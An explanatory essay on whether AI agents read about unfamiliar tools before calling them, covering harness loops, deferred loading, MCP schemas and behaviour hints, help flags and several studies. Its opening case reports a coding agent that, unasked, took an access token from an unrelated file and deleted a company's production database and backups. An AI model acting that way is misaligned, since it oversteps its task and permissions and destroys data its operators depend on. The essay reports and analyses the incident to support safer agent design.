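# Whether AI agents read about an unfamiliar tool before they first use it

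## How agents come to use tools they do not know

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. Most of its actions are calls to tools. A tool is anything the agent can call to get information or change something, such as a command, function, web interface or script. Agents regularly encounter tools they have not used before. They can first read about the tool in its help text, manual page, structured description or source code, look for an option that previews the effect of a call, or make the call and see what happens.

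### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was the code editor Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of a system that developers use for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It searched for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent a single request to Railway's API (the interface through which programs control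 the service). The request contained only the name of the operation, volumeDelete, and the identifier of a volume. That volume held the production database, and deleting it also deleted the backups.

Crane then asked the agent why it had done this. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, that it had not checked whether other environments shared the volume, and that it had not read Railway's documentation on this.

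PocketOS got its data back. Crane wrote his post while the company was running on a three-month-old backup, and Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, still gave that backup as the means of recovery in May. But Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported that the data was restored within 30 minutes of Crane and Railway's chief executive making contact, and that both confirmed the restoration. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also wrote, for Railway, that the customer had all its data again. Railway has since changed the API to delay deletions by 48 hours, during which the customer can undo them.

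Reading the documentation would have given the agent part of the information it lacked. Ten days before the deletion, Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* already warned that the call permanently deletes the volume and all its data. Railway's *Backups* adds that wiping a volume deletes all backups, a line Crane quoted in his post the day after the deletion. However, the agent said its mistake was about which environments the deletion would reach, and the API page is less direct about that. Its one sentence on deletion does not mention environments. A careful reader could still have inferred that the deletion might reach beyond staging, because the page defines a "volume instance" as a volume in a specific environment, and the delete operation applies to the volume, not the instance.

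If the agent had read only Railway's volumes documentation, the 48-hour recovery window described there might have misled it into deleting the volume with more confidence. On 13 April another Railway customer reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong volume through the same operation (antjanlaban, 2026). A Railway employee replied that the window covered only deletions made through the dashboard, the website where customers manage their services.

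The agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. A language model asked to explain an earlier action generates new text from the conversation, which would normally include its calls, its rules and the user's question. An admission of carelessness fits that material well, whether or not the agent made anything like a guess before the call. The Verge, in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”*, advised readers to treat the details with caution because some came from the chatbot. A complete log would show whether the agent had opened a documentation page, but not whether reading it would have stopped the agent. Crane's post contains only the command and the explanation.

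The command itself is firmer evidence. It used an existing operation with the right kind of argument, and Railway's API carried it out. The agent had enough information to make the call but, if its explanation is right, not enough to foresee the effect.

### The agent loop

An agent consists of a model and a harness, a program that shows the model the available tools, carries out its calls and returns the results. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven harnesses, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, and found variations of the same loop in all of them.

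In the usual loop, the harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, the tool descriptions and the session history. The model's response may contain one or more tool calls. The harness executes them and adds the results to the history, and the model runs again on the longer text. In most of the eleven harnesses in the study, the loop ends when the model answers without calling a tool. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, implements the loop in roughly 100 lines of Python. It queries the model, runs the shell commands in the answer, appends the output to a list of messages and starts again.

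This loop has no separate step for reading. To open a help text, the agent has to make a call, just as it would to use the tool itself, and the harness runs whichever call the model produces, subject to any permission checks. Several harnesses accept more than one call in a response and run them at the same time. If an agent requests a manual page and runs the command in the same response, the manual arrives too late to affect the command. To prevent the equivalent error with files, the French company Mistral instructs the model in its harness, Mistral Vibe, not to edit a file in the same turn in which it first reads it.

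Barbaste and colleagues found rules in three of the eleven harnesses that require an agent to read code before editing it. These rules apply to a project's own code, not to a tool's documentation, and a harness may not enforce a written rule. According to its description, the edit tool in OpenCode, an open-source harness, returns an error if the agent has not read the file first, but the researchers found no code in the tool that tracks what the agent has read.

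### Terminal commands, MCP servers and skills

Harnesses come with their own tools, such as those for reading and editing files, and the harness developers write the tools' descriptions. Agents get other tools mainly through the terminal, MCP servers and skills.

A harness that gives the model a terminal gives it access, through that one tool, to every program on the machine and every web service those programs can reach. The harness describes the terminal but does not have to describe the programs, so the agent relies on memory or requests their help text. Mini-SWE-Agent's only tool is a terminal. The agent behind the deletion at PocketOS also used a terminal. It ran curl, a common program for sending web requests, so the unfamiliar part was the Railway operation that the request called.

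The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets a separate program, called a server, offer tools to an agent. Each tool comes with a schema, a structured description of its name, purpose, parameters and parameter types, so the harness can show the model how to call the tool before the model first tries it. Eight of the eleven harnesses support MCP. The developers of Pi, a deliberately small harness, reject the protocol and recommend command-line programs with README files instead.

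A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent can open when it is relevant to a task. Its main file begins with a short header with at least a name and a description. An MCP server adds operations, whereas a skill often explains how to use operations the agent already has. Nine of the eleven harnesses support skills; Mini-SWE-Agent and Aider, an older open-source coding agent, do not.

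A vendor can offer the same service to agents in all three ways. Abdelwahab describes a Railway command-line program, a Railway MCP server with a fixed set of tools, and Railway skills that explain what an environment is and what to check before deploying. In the PocketOS deletion, the agent instead called the API directly, which required only a token and a terminal. Even if a vendor writes good descriptions for the routes it wants agents to use, it can't be sure that they will use them.

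### What the agent has before it looks

Some of an agent's knowledge of a new tool comes from training. A model whose training data contained many examples of a program can often call it correctly without reading about it first. Abdelwahab observes, without giving figures, that most coding agents can use a command-line program without first receiving its full schema.

A model's memory of a tool can be out of date, or can be about a similar case instead. Railway's API deleted volumes immediately until late April 2026, and since then it has waited 48 hours. A model that learned from older pages would expect immediate deletion. A model that applied the dashboard's 48-hour rule to the API would have been wrong before the change and right only by accident after it. Either model might still write the call without difficulty.

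The harness supplies a second body of information in the context, the text the model processes at each turn. This information usually includes general instructions, tool descriptions, a list of skills, and the project's instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which explains how to work in that project. The amount varies widely between harnesses. Pi's own system prompt is 30 to 40 lines long, while Claude Code builds its prompt from a dozen or more sections and has 43 tools to describe.

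The context can also lose information during a session. Once the conversation passes a set length, seven of the eleven harnesses replace older history with a model-written summary. A tool description the agent read early in the session may then be reduced to a line in the summary or lost. Claude Code partly compensates by restoring up to five files after a summary and keeping skills, though it cuts each skill to 25,000 tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes).

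The agent must fetch everything else, including the help text of a command, the body of a skill, pages on the vendor's website and the source code. This is passive inspection, in which the agent learns about a tool without running the operation in question. The PocketOS agent searched the files for a token before it made its call, but by its own account it did not fetch the documentation.

### Deferred loading

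Harness developers have been moving material out of the context, so that the agent must fetch it. Full tool descriptions take up room in the prompt, and every MCP server adds more. Deferred loading saves tokens by showing the agent only tool names or short summaries until the agent asks for a full description. In the April 2026 edition of their study, Barbaste and colleagues presented deferred loading as a feature of Claude Code alone. By July they had found independent versions in other harnesses, including Hermes, an open-source harness from Nous Research.

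| Harness | What it holds back | How the agent gets the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Tools that its developers have marked for deferral | A search tool, by keyword or exact name |
| Codex CLI | Tools from MCP servers, by default | A search tool that ranks tool descriptions by the words they contain |
| Hermes | MCP and plugin schemas, when they would exceed 10% of the context window | Separate tools for searching, describing and calling |
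| OpenCode | The bodies of skills; in an experimental mode, the individual MCP tools | A skill tool; in the experimental mode, scripts that the model writes and runs against the catalogue |

Eight of the nine harnesses that support skills load only metadata at the start, typically the name and description, and fetch the body on demand. The exception is OpenClaw, an assistant that works through messaging services and passes coding tasks to other agents. It loads skills in full at the start, but first removes those that the machine cannot run, for instance because a required program is missing. OpenHands, another open-source harness, also loaded its skills in full in April but had switched to loading only metadata by July. Hermes divides the material further, into an index in the prompt, the text of the skill, and the files that text links to, so an agent can stop reading at any level.

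These findings come from source code, so they show what the harnesses allow but not how often agents open a tool's description. The Claude Code findings also rest on a source snapshot from March 2026, and Anthropic has updated the product since.

Even so, the change in design means that agents now often choose whether to read a tool's full description. When a harness loads every schema at the start, the model receives the description without having to ask for it. With deferred loading, the agent sees a name and perhaps a one-line summary, and uses these and whatever it remembers to decide whether to open the rest.

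Whether an agent can choose to skip the reading depends on how it reaches the tool. Claude Code leaves a deferred tool out of the initial prompt, so the agent would normally have to search for the tool before calling it. With a skill, the agent can see the name in the list and type a command from memory without opening the skill. Some harnesses load skills automatically. Codex CLI inserts the body of a skill when the user names it or when the harness detects that the skill is in use, and both Claude Code and OpenHands can activate a skill when the agent touches matching files. Agents have always been able to run terminal programs without reading about them first.

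It matters how often agents read about an unfamiliar tool before first calling it when nobody has told them to. Whether they do so often enough depends on the tokens and time that reading takes and the errors it prevents. If they read too rarely, the practical question is whether instructions, tool design or training would make them read more often.

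## What counts as passive inspection and as an unfamiliar tool

To measure how often agents read about a tool before first using it, researchers have to decide which actions count as reading and which tools count as unfamiliar. Some commands that look like reading also run the program, and a tool with a well-known name can do something the agent has never encountered.

### Two conditions

Passive inspection is learning about a tool without running the specific operation the agent is considering and without changing anything outside the agent's own context. Running the program's other operations can still count if they change nothing outside that context. In the PocketOS case, the operation was deleting one volume. Reading Railway's page on volumes would have been passive inspection, but sending the same delete request for an empty volume would not, even if nobody needed that volume.

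The condition that nothing changes excludes only changes that someone might have to undo or that alter how the tool or the system behaves later. Passive inspection may still have other effects. For example, fetching a web page adds a line to the server's log, and opening a file can update its access time.

Agents have other ways of finding out what a tool does, and someone going through a log could mistake them for reading:

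- A test call runs the operation, usually on a small or harmless input. It can reveal behaviour that no document describes, but if the operation sends an email, so does the test.
- A dry run submits the planned operation and asks the tool to report the effect without producing it. When this works, nothing changes. However, the agent depends on the tool to hold back, and some tools do so only in part.
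- A check after the action, such as listing the remaining volumes after a deletion, comes too late to prevent anything.
- Asking a person leaves the tool alone, but it takes up that person's time, and the answer may include permission as well as information. An agent that always asks may never read anything.

A study that counted test calls as reading would make agents look more careful than they are. But when the harness has already put a tool's schema in the agent's prompt, the log contains no separate act of reading, so a researcher who counted only opened documents would wrongly record that the agent had not read about the tool.

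### Asking a program for help

The usual way to learn about a command-line program is to run it with the flag `--help`. This starts the program, so whether it counts as passive inspection depends on what the program does with the flag. Under the convention of GNU, the free-software project behind many standard Linux commands, a program that receives `--help` should print brief documentation, ignore the other arguments and exit without performing its normal function. Running a program that follows this convention with `--help` meets both conditions for passive inspection.

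GNU's *Common options* describes an exception. Many basic GNU commands accept arbitrary strings as arguments, and these commands treat `--help` as a request for help only when it is the sole argument. If an agent adds `--help` to the end of a complete command of this kind, the program may run as normal and treat the flag as extra input. The agent should instead run the program with `--help` as its only argument.

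The usual example of a program that acts on the `--help` flag is `hostname` on older Unix systems. In illumos' *HOSTNAME(1)*, a 1992 manual page for an operating system in the Solaris family, the command has no options. Without an argument, it prints the machine's name. With an argument, it sets the name if the user is the super-user, the account with full control of the machine. The page does not mention `--help`, but if the super-user ran `hostname --help`, a program that worked exactly as described would rename the machine "--help". On a system with GNU's *hostname*, the same command prints a usage message and changes nothing.

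An agent that is unsure about the flag can open the manual page with `man`, which displays stored text without starting the program it describes. This would have been enough in the `hostname` case, because the 1992 page makes clear that an argument sets the name. `man` isn't always a substitute, since a program may have no manual page or the page may be for another version.

### Downloading Python packages and viewing their documentation

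An agent may want to read a library's source code before installing it. With Python packages, the download itself can run the library's code.

The `download` command in pip, Python's standard installer, may run code that a package's author wrote, although it sounds passive. According to pip's documentation, the command does the same resolution and downloading as `pip install`, but puts the files in a directory instead of installing them. Resolution means working out which other packages the requested one needs, and in which versions, and pip usually needs the package's metadata to do this. pip's *Build System Interface* explains that, for a source package, pip prepares a build environment, installs the packages needed for the build, and can then call the build backend to generate the metadata. The build backend is the program that turns the source into an installable package, and it may run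 the author's code.

Astral, which develops the rival installer uv, warns in its contributor instructions, *Contributing*, that building a source package can run arbitrary code and make unwanted changes to the system, even when the installer is only resolving requirements. Astral provides a container, an isolated environment, for developers who do not trust the packages they are resolving. In *Python packaging*, the blogger zahlman advises readers never to use pip to download an untrusted source package, or even to do a dry run with one. He recommends getting the file directly from the package index's website or API.

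Many packages can be downloaded without running any of their code because they are available as wheels, which are prebuilt. According to Astral's *build failures*, uv gets metadata from a wheel if one exists, then tries plain metadata files inside the source package, and builds the package only if both attempts fail. With pip, an agent can add `--only-binary=:all:` to refuse source packages. The command then fails if a package has no wheel, which is safer than building the package when the agent only wants to inspect it. A wheel for a library written entirely in Python normally contains the readable source, but one with compiled parts may not.

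Python's documentation viewer, *pydoc*, can also run code. According to its own documentation, it imports a module to find the module's documentation, and importing executes any code at the top level. Suppose a script deletes old files as soon as it starts and lacks the standard guard that limits such code to direct runs. Asking *pydoc* for the script's documentation would then delete the files. This breaks both conditions, because the agent has run the operation it was trying to learn about. Opening the script as plain text would have been safe.

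The viewer has an advantage over a website because it documents the version of the module that Python would import in the current environment, while an online page may describe a different version.

### Listing the tools of a local MCP server

The client, the part of the harness that communicates with an MCP server, finds out which tools the server offers by sending it a `tools/list` request. A remote server is already running on another machine, so the client only has to send the request. A local server commonly uses the transport described in Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), in which the client launches the server as a subprocess (a program it controls on the same machine) and exchanges messages with it through the server's standard input and output.

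The descriptions therefore come from a program that is already running. Before it returns the first one, the server could create a file, open a network connection or fetch an update. The stdio rules govern message format and how to stop the process, not what else the program does. The July 2026 version of the protocol added an optional request, server/discover. The announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026) describes it as a way to learn a server's capabilities before doing anything else, but a local server still has to be running to answer it.

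Listing the tools does not run any of them. Whether anything else changes depends on the server's start-up code. To learn what a local server offers without starting it, an agent has to rely on a README, the source code or some other stored description.

Often a person, rather than the agent, decides to start the server by adding it to the harness's configuration. The harness then starts the server and collects the schemas. Any effects of starting the server happen before the model sees a schema, and reading the schema has no further effects. When the agent installs and configures a new server in the middle of a task, it takes on the risk of those effects itself.

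The list may also depend on who requests it. Model Context Protocol (2026) lets a server limit the list to the tools that the caller's permissions allow. An agent with a restricted access token may see a shorter list than its user would, so it should not conclude that an unlisted operation does not exist.

### From a file at rest to a real call

The table ranks ways of learning about an unfamiliar tool, roughly from least to most risky. Each one depends on an assumption that the agent often can't check beforehand.

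| What the agent does | What it assumes | What happens if the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a file at rest, such as source code, a README or a manual page | The file matches the installed version | The agent learns something false, but nothing else changes |
| Opens a page on the vendor's website | The page matches the version in use, and the request only returns the page | The agent learns something false or, rarely, triggers an action |
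| Asks a running server for its list of tools | The server only returns descriptions | The server does something else as well |
| Downloads a package in order to read it | The installer does not build the package | Unknown code runs with the agent's permissions |
| Runs the program with `--help` | The program recognises the flag and stops there | The program treats the flag as input and acts on it |
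| Starts a local server or imports a module to get its descriptions | The start-up code is harmless | Unknown code changes files or settings |
| Does a dry run | The preview option holds back every effect | Some or all of the planned operation takes place |
| Makes a test call | The input is harmless and separate from anything important | The operation affects real data |
| Makes the real call | The agent has understood the operation | The full effect takes place |

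Reading files and ordinary web pages is passive inspection. Requesting a tool list, downloading a package, using a help flag or launching a server counts only if the program behaves as assumed, so a researcher classifying a log would need to know how that program works. A test call does not count, because it runs the operation.

Dry runs are harder to classify, because a successful one changes nothing and help flags also depend on the program honoring them. I would distinguish the two by what the command contains. A help request need not name a target, so a program that ignores the flag has little to act on, although a single odd argument can be enough, as with `hostname`. A dry run normally includes the real target and all the real settings, so a program that ignores the preview option could carry out the operation.

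The order is not strict. Starting a widely used server from a trusted vendor is probably safer than running an unknown script's help command. The riskier steps can also give better information, since an installed program's help text usually matches the installed version. An agent can start by reading files and move on to riskier steps only if it doesn't find its answer there.

Even the safest kind of reading can affect the agent, because a tool's description enters its context and may contain instructions. The March 2025 MCP specification, in a copy hosted by Glama (2025), therefore classes descriptions of tool behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

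### What makes a tool unfamiliar

A tool's name is a poor indicator of whether an agent knows the tool. The agent needs to know the exact operation, in the installed version and in the environment where the call will run. A change in any of these can make a familiar command unfamiliar.

The command `killall` does different things on Linux and Solaris. On Linux, it stops the processes with the program name the user gives it. On Solaris, according to Oracle's *killall*, it stops all active processes not directly involved in shutting down the machine, and only the super-user can run it. The Linux manual page, *killall(1)*, includes a warning that the command may not have the desired effect on other systems, especially when a privileged user types it. An agent that has seen thousands of Linux examples of `killall` still does not know what the command does on Solaris.

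Smaller differences can also matter. In the later version of `hostname` documented by Oracle, a new name is permanent unless the user adds `-t`, which makes it last only until the next restart. The 1992 manual page does not list this option. GNU cautions against relying on the behaviour of its own `hostname` in portable scripts, because other packages supply a command with the same name.

An online service can change while the agent's machine stays the same. Railway's delete operation kept its name when the company added the 48-hour delay. The July 2026 version of MCP dropped the opening handshake that earlier versions required, so a model that learned to write MCP clients from older examples would still include it. Other operations are too new for a model to remember, such as functions added to the web framework Next.js after the model's training data was collected.

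A first use is the first call in a session that makes a given tool perform a given operation, whether or not that operation is unfamiliar. An agent's first `git status` in a session counts, though it is hardly unfamiliar and few people would want the agent to read the manual for it. An agent can also run `git status` ten times before it meets its first unfamiliar Git operation.

### A test of familiarity

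*Help Me*, a third-party skill for OpenAI's Codex, treats a command as familiar if the agent can explain what the command will do, which target, path or object it will touch, and what the important flags or subcommands change. The agent runs familiar commands directly and checks the help first for others. The skill applies this test to the exact command instead of using a fixed list of safe programs. For example, it treats `git status` as familiar but gives `git rebase --rebase-merges` as a command to check.

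If the PocketOS agent's own account is right, its deletion would have failed this test on the second question, what the command will touch.

*Help Me* also sets an order for looking things up, with `--help` first and the manual page only after other forms of built-in help. This order is convenient because many programs support the flag and the output is often short. Starting with the manual page is safer when an unknown program might respond to the flag by doing something other than printing help.

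A more serious weakness of the test is that the agent has to judge its own knowledge, and a language model can explain a command clearly whether or not the explanation is true. The test will catch an agent that has no answer but is less likely to catch one that has a confident wrong answer. A stricter version would also ask whether the answer came from a document the agent has opened in this session, the result of an earlier call, or memory. The skill comes with no measurements of whether either question changes what agents do.

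### The dates in MCP-Universe

Luo, Shen and colleagues (2025) at Salesforce recorded a mistake of this kind in *MCP-Universe*, a set of 231 tasks built around 11 real MCP servers with 133 tools, covering areas such as finance, maps and web browsing. The best model they tested, GPT-5, completed 43.72% of the tasks. Their error analysis showed that models often failed to use the tools correctly because they were unfamiliar with the tools' interfaces and constraints.

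Luo and colleagues give an example from the Yahoo Finance server. To retrieve a stock price, the agent must give a start date and a different end date. The models frequently gave the same date for both, and the call failed. Luo and colleagues do not report how many times this happened.

The mistake is understandable, because a person who wanted the price on one day might well enter that day as both the start and the end. This would work in an interface that includes the end date in the period. The models may have applied a rule that is right for many tools to one that excludes the end date.

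The example also shows that a model can have a tool's description and still be unfamiliar with the tool. Luo and colleagues' prompt has a slot for the tool descriptions before the question and instructs the model to use only the tools defined there, so the models had more information than the tool's name. Either the description stated that the dates must differ and the models overlooked it, or it did not and rereading it would not have helped.

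To address the problem, the researchers added an exploration phase in which the model could interact freely with the tools before using what it had learned to attempt the task. This counts as test calling here, because the model learns by running the operations. Exploration could reveal a rule that the description leaves out. For example, a model that tries two identical dates gets an error and can try something else.

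Free practice had mixed results. GPT-4.1 improved by 7.69 percentage points in browser automation, to 30.77%, but did not improve in finance. Claude Sonnet 4 improved by 7.50 points in finance, to 62.50%, but got worse in browser automation. Each gain amounts to three additional tasks, out of 39 in browser automation and 40 in finance. The models also ran at a setting that makes their answers vary between attempts, so differences of this size could easily be chance. The models date from 2025 and newer ones may make fewer such errors, but the experiment gives little reason to think that free practice is a dependable remedy.

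Free practice is also much safer with some tools than with others. Looking up a few extra stock prices uses only time and tokens. The benchmark's GitHub server lets an agent edit code and create repositories, so exploring it freely on a real account could leave changes behind. Luo and colleagues suggest that exploration may work better for tasks that involve finding information than for tasks that require planning changes.

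### Why an agent may not notice that it is guessing

When a model writes a tool call from memory, it may remember the operation correctly or fill a gap with a plausible guess. Either way, it produces a tool name and a set of arguments, and the call does not show which arguments were guessed. The model may have some internal signal of uncertainty, but the usual harness does not put that signal into the context, where the agent could act on it.

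The harness does not make up for this. It can check that a date is in the right format or that a required argument is present, but two identical dates pass both checks, and so does the identifier of a volume that turns out to hold the production database.

The agent may discover its mistake only if the tool rejects the call. The finance server returned an error, so the models had a chance to correct themselves with little harm done. Railway's API carried out the PocketOS agent's call, so that agent had no such chance. An agent that reads the documentation only after an error will do reasonably well with tools that reject bad calls, but badly with tools that carry them out.

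## What help text, schemas, server metadata and source code can tell an agent

An agent that wants to know what an unfamiliar call will do has five questions to answer:

- Syntax: how must it write the call?
- Target: which object will the call act on?
- Scope: what else will change as a result?
- Reversibility: can anyone undo the change, and for how long?
- Credentials: which token or account will the call use, and what does that allow?

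The PocketOS agent got the syntax right but, if its account is accurate, was wrong about the scope. Documentation is usually most complete on syntax, which is also where the tool is most likely to catch a mistake. Answers to the other four questions are patchier, and an agent may have to combine several sources to find them.

### Help text and manual pages

A help flag or `man` may show an agent only part of a program's documentation, because programs with subcommands often document each one separately. For example, `git commit` has different flags from `git`, so an agent that reads only the top-level help may miss the option it needs.

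Help text mostly covers syntax. It lists the flags, the values they take and sometimes the defaults, and it may list a preview option. It also shows which argument specifies the target, although a program may take the target from a configuration file if the user omits that argument. Manual pages are longer and often describe the files and environment variables a program uses, so an agent can find out there which credentials the program will use.

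Whether a tool's description covers scope and reversibility depends more on how thorough the author was. A summary such as "delete a volume" is accurate whether or not the deletion also removes the backups.

### A command checker built on help text

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) describes a verifier that checks shell commands before they run. It has the shell parse the command without executing it (`bash -n`), looks for the program on the machine (`which`), and compares each flag with those it has extracted from the program's `--help` output, `-h` output and manual page. It extracted flags for 91.1% of the 482 tools tested. For the rest, it has no list to check against, so it accepts any flags.

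The test set contained 9,930 commands. Of these, 1,986 were valid commands from tldr, a community collection of short usage examples. Althoubi produced the rest by introducing four kinds of error, with 1,986 commands for each.

The verifier caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10.0% of the valid ones. Once it had stored a tool's flags, it checked each command in a median of 2.55 milliseconds, fast enough for a harness to check every command an agent writes. Extracting the flags the first time finished within 2.85 seconds in 95% of cases.

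| Error | How Althoubi confirmed that the command was invalid | How the verifier looks for the error | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent program | `which` does not find it | `which` | 100% |
| Malformed syntax | `bash -n` rejects it | `bash -n` | 100% |
| Invalid long flag | The flag is absent from a set extracted from `--help`, `-h` and `man` | Comparison with flags extracted from the same sources | 91.6% |
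| Invalid short flag | As for long flags | As for long flags | 91.6% |

The overall figure of 95.8% is the average of the four rates. The tests in the second column are nearly the same as the verifier's checks, although Althoubi describes them as independent of the verifier. For nonexistent programs and malformed syntax, the same command both defines and detects the error, which guaranteed a score of 100%.

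The flag results have the same weakness. Althoubi counted a flag as invalid if it was absent from the extracted flags, and the verifier rejects flags for the same reason. The verifier should therefore reject almost any invented flag if the extraction found the tool's flags, but it lets the invented flag through if the extraction found nothing. This explains why the share of invalid flags caught, 91.6%, is so close to the share of tools with extracted flags, 91.1%. Althoubi also attributes the misses to extraction coverage. The result mainly measures how often a parser can find flags in help text, so it is weak evidence of how reliably help text exposes real mistakes.

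As an independent test, a researcher could run each altered command in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and record whether the program rejected the flag. This would also identify flags that a program accepts but does not document, and flags that it has dropped but the manual still lists.

The false-positive rate is better evidence, because the valid commands came from tldr rather than the help text. The verifier rejected 198 of them, each time because the extraction had missed a flag. These commands involved 95 tools, with no more than eight commands from any one tool, so a few badly documented programs can't explain the result. Althoubi attributes the gaps to the parser and to the quality of the help text, but does not count how many of the flags were missing from the text. A language model might recognise a flag whose layout defeats the parser, but it can't find one in help text that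 omits it. An agent should therefore not conclude from help text alone that an option does not exist.

A second version of the verifier accepts any flag with one dash and several letters, since this could be one flag or several short flags run together. The change reduced false positives to 7.0% without letting through more invalid commands. However, the test set contained no errors of this form, which the new version would miss and an agent might make in real use.

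The study also does not show how many real mistakes the verifier would catch. Althoubi collected only 42 shell commands from one of Anthropic's Claude language models, and all of them were valid. The tests ran on a single Linux machine.

Even a perfect verifier of this kind would only establish that a command is well formed. Althoubi acknowledges that it cannot catch a valid command with a harmful effect. For example, `killall` on Solaris would pass all three checks, but an agent that ran it to stop one stuck process would stop almost everything else on the machine too.

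### Tool schemas

An MCP tool's schema is normally in the prompt from the start, unless the harness uses deferred loading. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a tool definition contains a name, a description and an input schema, and may also include a display title, icons, an output schema and behaviour hints.

The input schema specifies the syntax of a call precisely. It lists each parameter with its type, marks the required ones and can forbid unlisted ones. It is less suited to rules that depend on circumstances. In one of the specification's examples, a travel tool rejects a departure date because it is not in the future. The parameter's type cannot express that rule, so the agent must find it in the description or learn it from the error.

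The parameters also show how a tool finds its target. Althoubi tested file-editing tools with 640 edits to 224 Python files. When a file had gained or lost one line since the agent read it, edits that identified lines by number silently corrupted 99.1% of the files. In unchanged files, edits that replaced a whole function by name changed the wrong one in 12.7% of cases, because another function had the same name.

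Exact search and replace, in which the agent quotes the text it wants to change, never altered the wrong place. But when the files had shifted or changed indentation, it succeeded in only 17.6% of trials and reported a failure in the rest. An agent that sees `start_line` and `end_line` in a schema therefore has a reason to reread the file just before editing. If the schema requires the old text instead, an outdated view of the file will usually produce an error that the agent can correct.

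A target can also be hidden inside an argument. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* describes `execute_sql`, a tool that runs queries on BigQuery, the company's data warehouse. The schema requires a project and a query, and the documentation explains that Google charges the query to that project. The query is a string that might read a table, delete rows or drop a whole dataset, and the schema does not distinguish between these operations. The names of the affected tables are also inside the string, so checking the project argument would not catch a query aimed at the wrong table. The output schema includes the number of affected rows and the bytes billed, but the agent gets those values only after the query has run.

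Server developers normally have to use a tool's description to say how long something lasts. The Model Context Protocol advises them to state there how long the server keeps anything the tool creates, and gives the example of a shopping basket that expires after 24 hours without activity. Developers don't have to follow this advice, so an agent that finds no such statement can't infer that the basket will last.

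A tool list can also go out of date during a session, because the server may add, remove or change tools. The server should notify clients that have subscribed to such changes. The client may reuse each list for a set period, which is five minutes in the specification's example. If the harness has not replaced the copy from earlier in the conversation, the agent may be relying on an even older list.

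An agent may not be able to tell from a tool's name which system a call will reach. Tool names need to be unique only within one server, so two servers in the same session may both offer a tool called `search`. The specification recommends that the client distinguish them, for instance by adding a server identifier as a prefix. It advises against relying on the name a server gives itself, because two servers may share a name.

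### The four MCP hints

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can attach four hints about a tool's behaviour. The Python library for the protocol's July 2026 version defines them as follows.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Value if the server leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes; when false, it only adds things | true |
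| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with an open world of external entities, as a web search does | true |

The hints about destructive and repeated calls matter only when the tool is not read-only. By default, a client should assume that a tool without hints can modify things and destroy data, is unsafe to repeat, and may reach outside systems.

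The July 2026 specification still requires clients to treat such information as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. A comment in the library goes further, advising clients never to base decisions about using a tool on hints from an untrusted server. The reason is that a server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes the user's files, as Model Context Protocol (2026) explains in a March blog post on the hints.

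When developers first discussed the proposed hints, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use information it could not trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore hints from untrusted servers. The developers decided to let each client choose how much to rely on the hints, based on the information it has about the server. In practice, most clients treat a server as trusted once the user has installed it. The requirement that servers be trusted therefore excludes very few hints, since an agent normally calls tools only from installed servers.

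Because the defaults are pessimistic, a client loses little by ignoring an untrusted server's hints. It would already assume that a tool is destructive, so a destructive label adds nothing. A read-only label is riskier because it might lead the client to skip a confirmation. But many servers provide no hints, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults, so an agent can't assume that its harness has screened an unlabelled tool.

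Even accurate hints describe only broad kinds of risk, so an agent cannot learn from them exactly what a call will affect or whether it can be undone. Deleting the same volume twice may do no more damage than deleting it once, so a server could correctly label the operation idempotent. Deleting data is destructive even if the service keeps the data for 48 hours and the user can restore it. Sending an email might count as purely additive, yet nobody can reliably take it back. None of the four hints covers cost or credentials.

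The hints also apply to the whole tool, regardless of the arguments. Google Cloud marks `execute_sql` as destructive and open-world, and as neither read-only nor idempotent. These labels are reasonable for a tool that can drop a table, but they still apply when the agent only wants to count rows. Google also offers `execute_sql_readonly`, which the description of `execute_sql` recommends using where possible. With two tools, the client can use the agent's choice to judge whether a call might change data.

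An interest group is considering changes to the hints. One question is whether clients should evaluate some of them at run time, which could help with tools like `execute_sql`. According to the group's charter, by Model Context Protocol, there are six separate proposals for changes.

The hints are primarily for the client, which can use them to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. The model can use them only if the harness includes them in the prompt. If the harness includes only the tool's name, description and input schema, the prompt will not contain the server's label marking the tool as destructive.

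### Reading source code for effects

Source code is the only one of these sources in which an agent can see what a program does, as opposed to what someone wrote about it. Reading all of it is often impractical. A quicker method is to start at the command the agent intends to run and follow the code to the places where it changes something:

1. Find out what the command name runs. As Althoubi notes, `which` misses aliases and shell functions. The shell's own `type` command recognises both.
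2. Find the entry point, the function that starts when the user runs the command. An installed Python package normally lists its commands in a file called `entry_points.txt`, and a JavaScript package lists them under `bin` in `package.json`. For an MCP server, the entry point is the function registered under the tool's name.
3. Follow the arguments to the function that handles the chosen subcommand. Note the value of every setting that the agent plans to leave out.
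4. Follow each function call until it reaches an effect or returns. A function's name is only a clue to what it does.
5. For each effect, work out where the target and the credentials come from. They may come from an argument, an environment variable or a configuration file.
6. Check what could prevent or undo the effect, such as a confirmation, a database transaction or a copy that the program makes first. Also check what remains changed if the program fails halfway.

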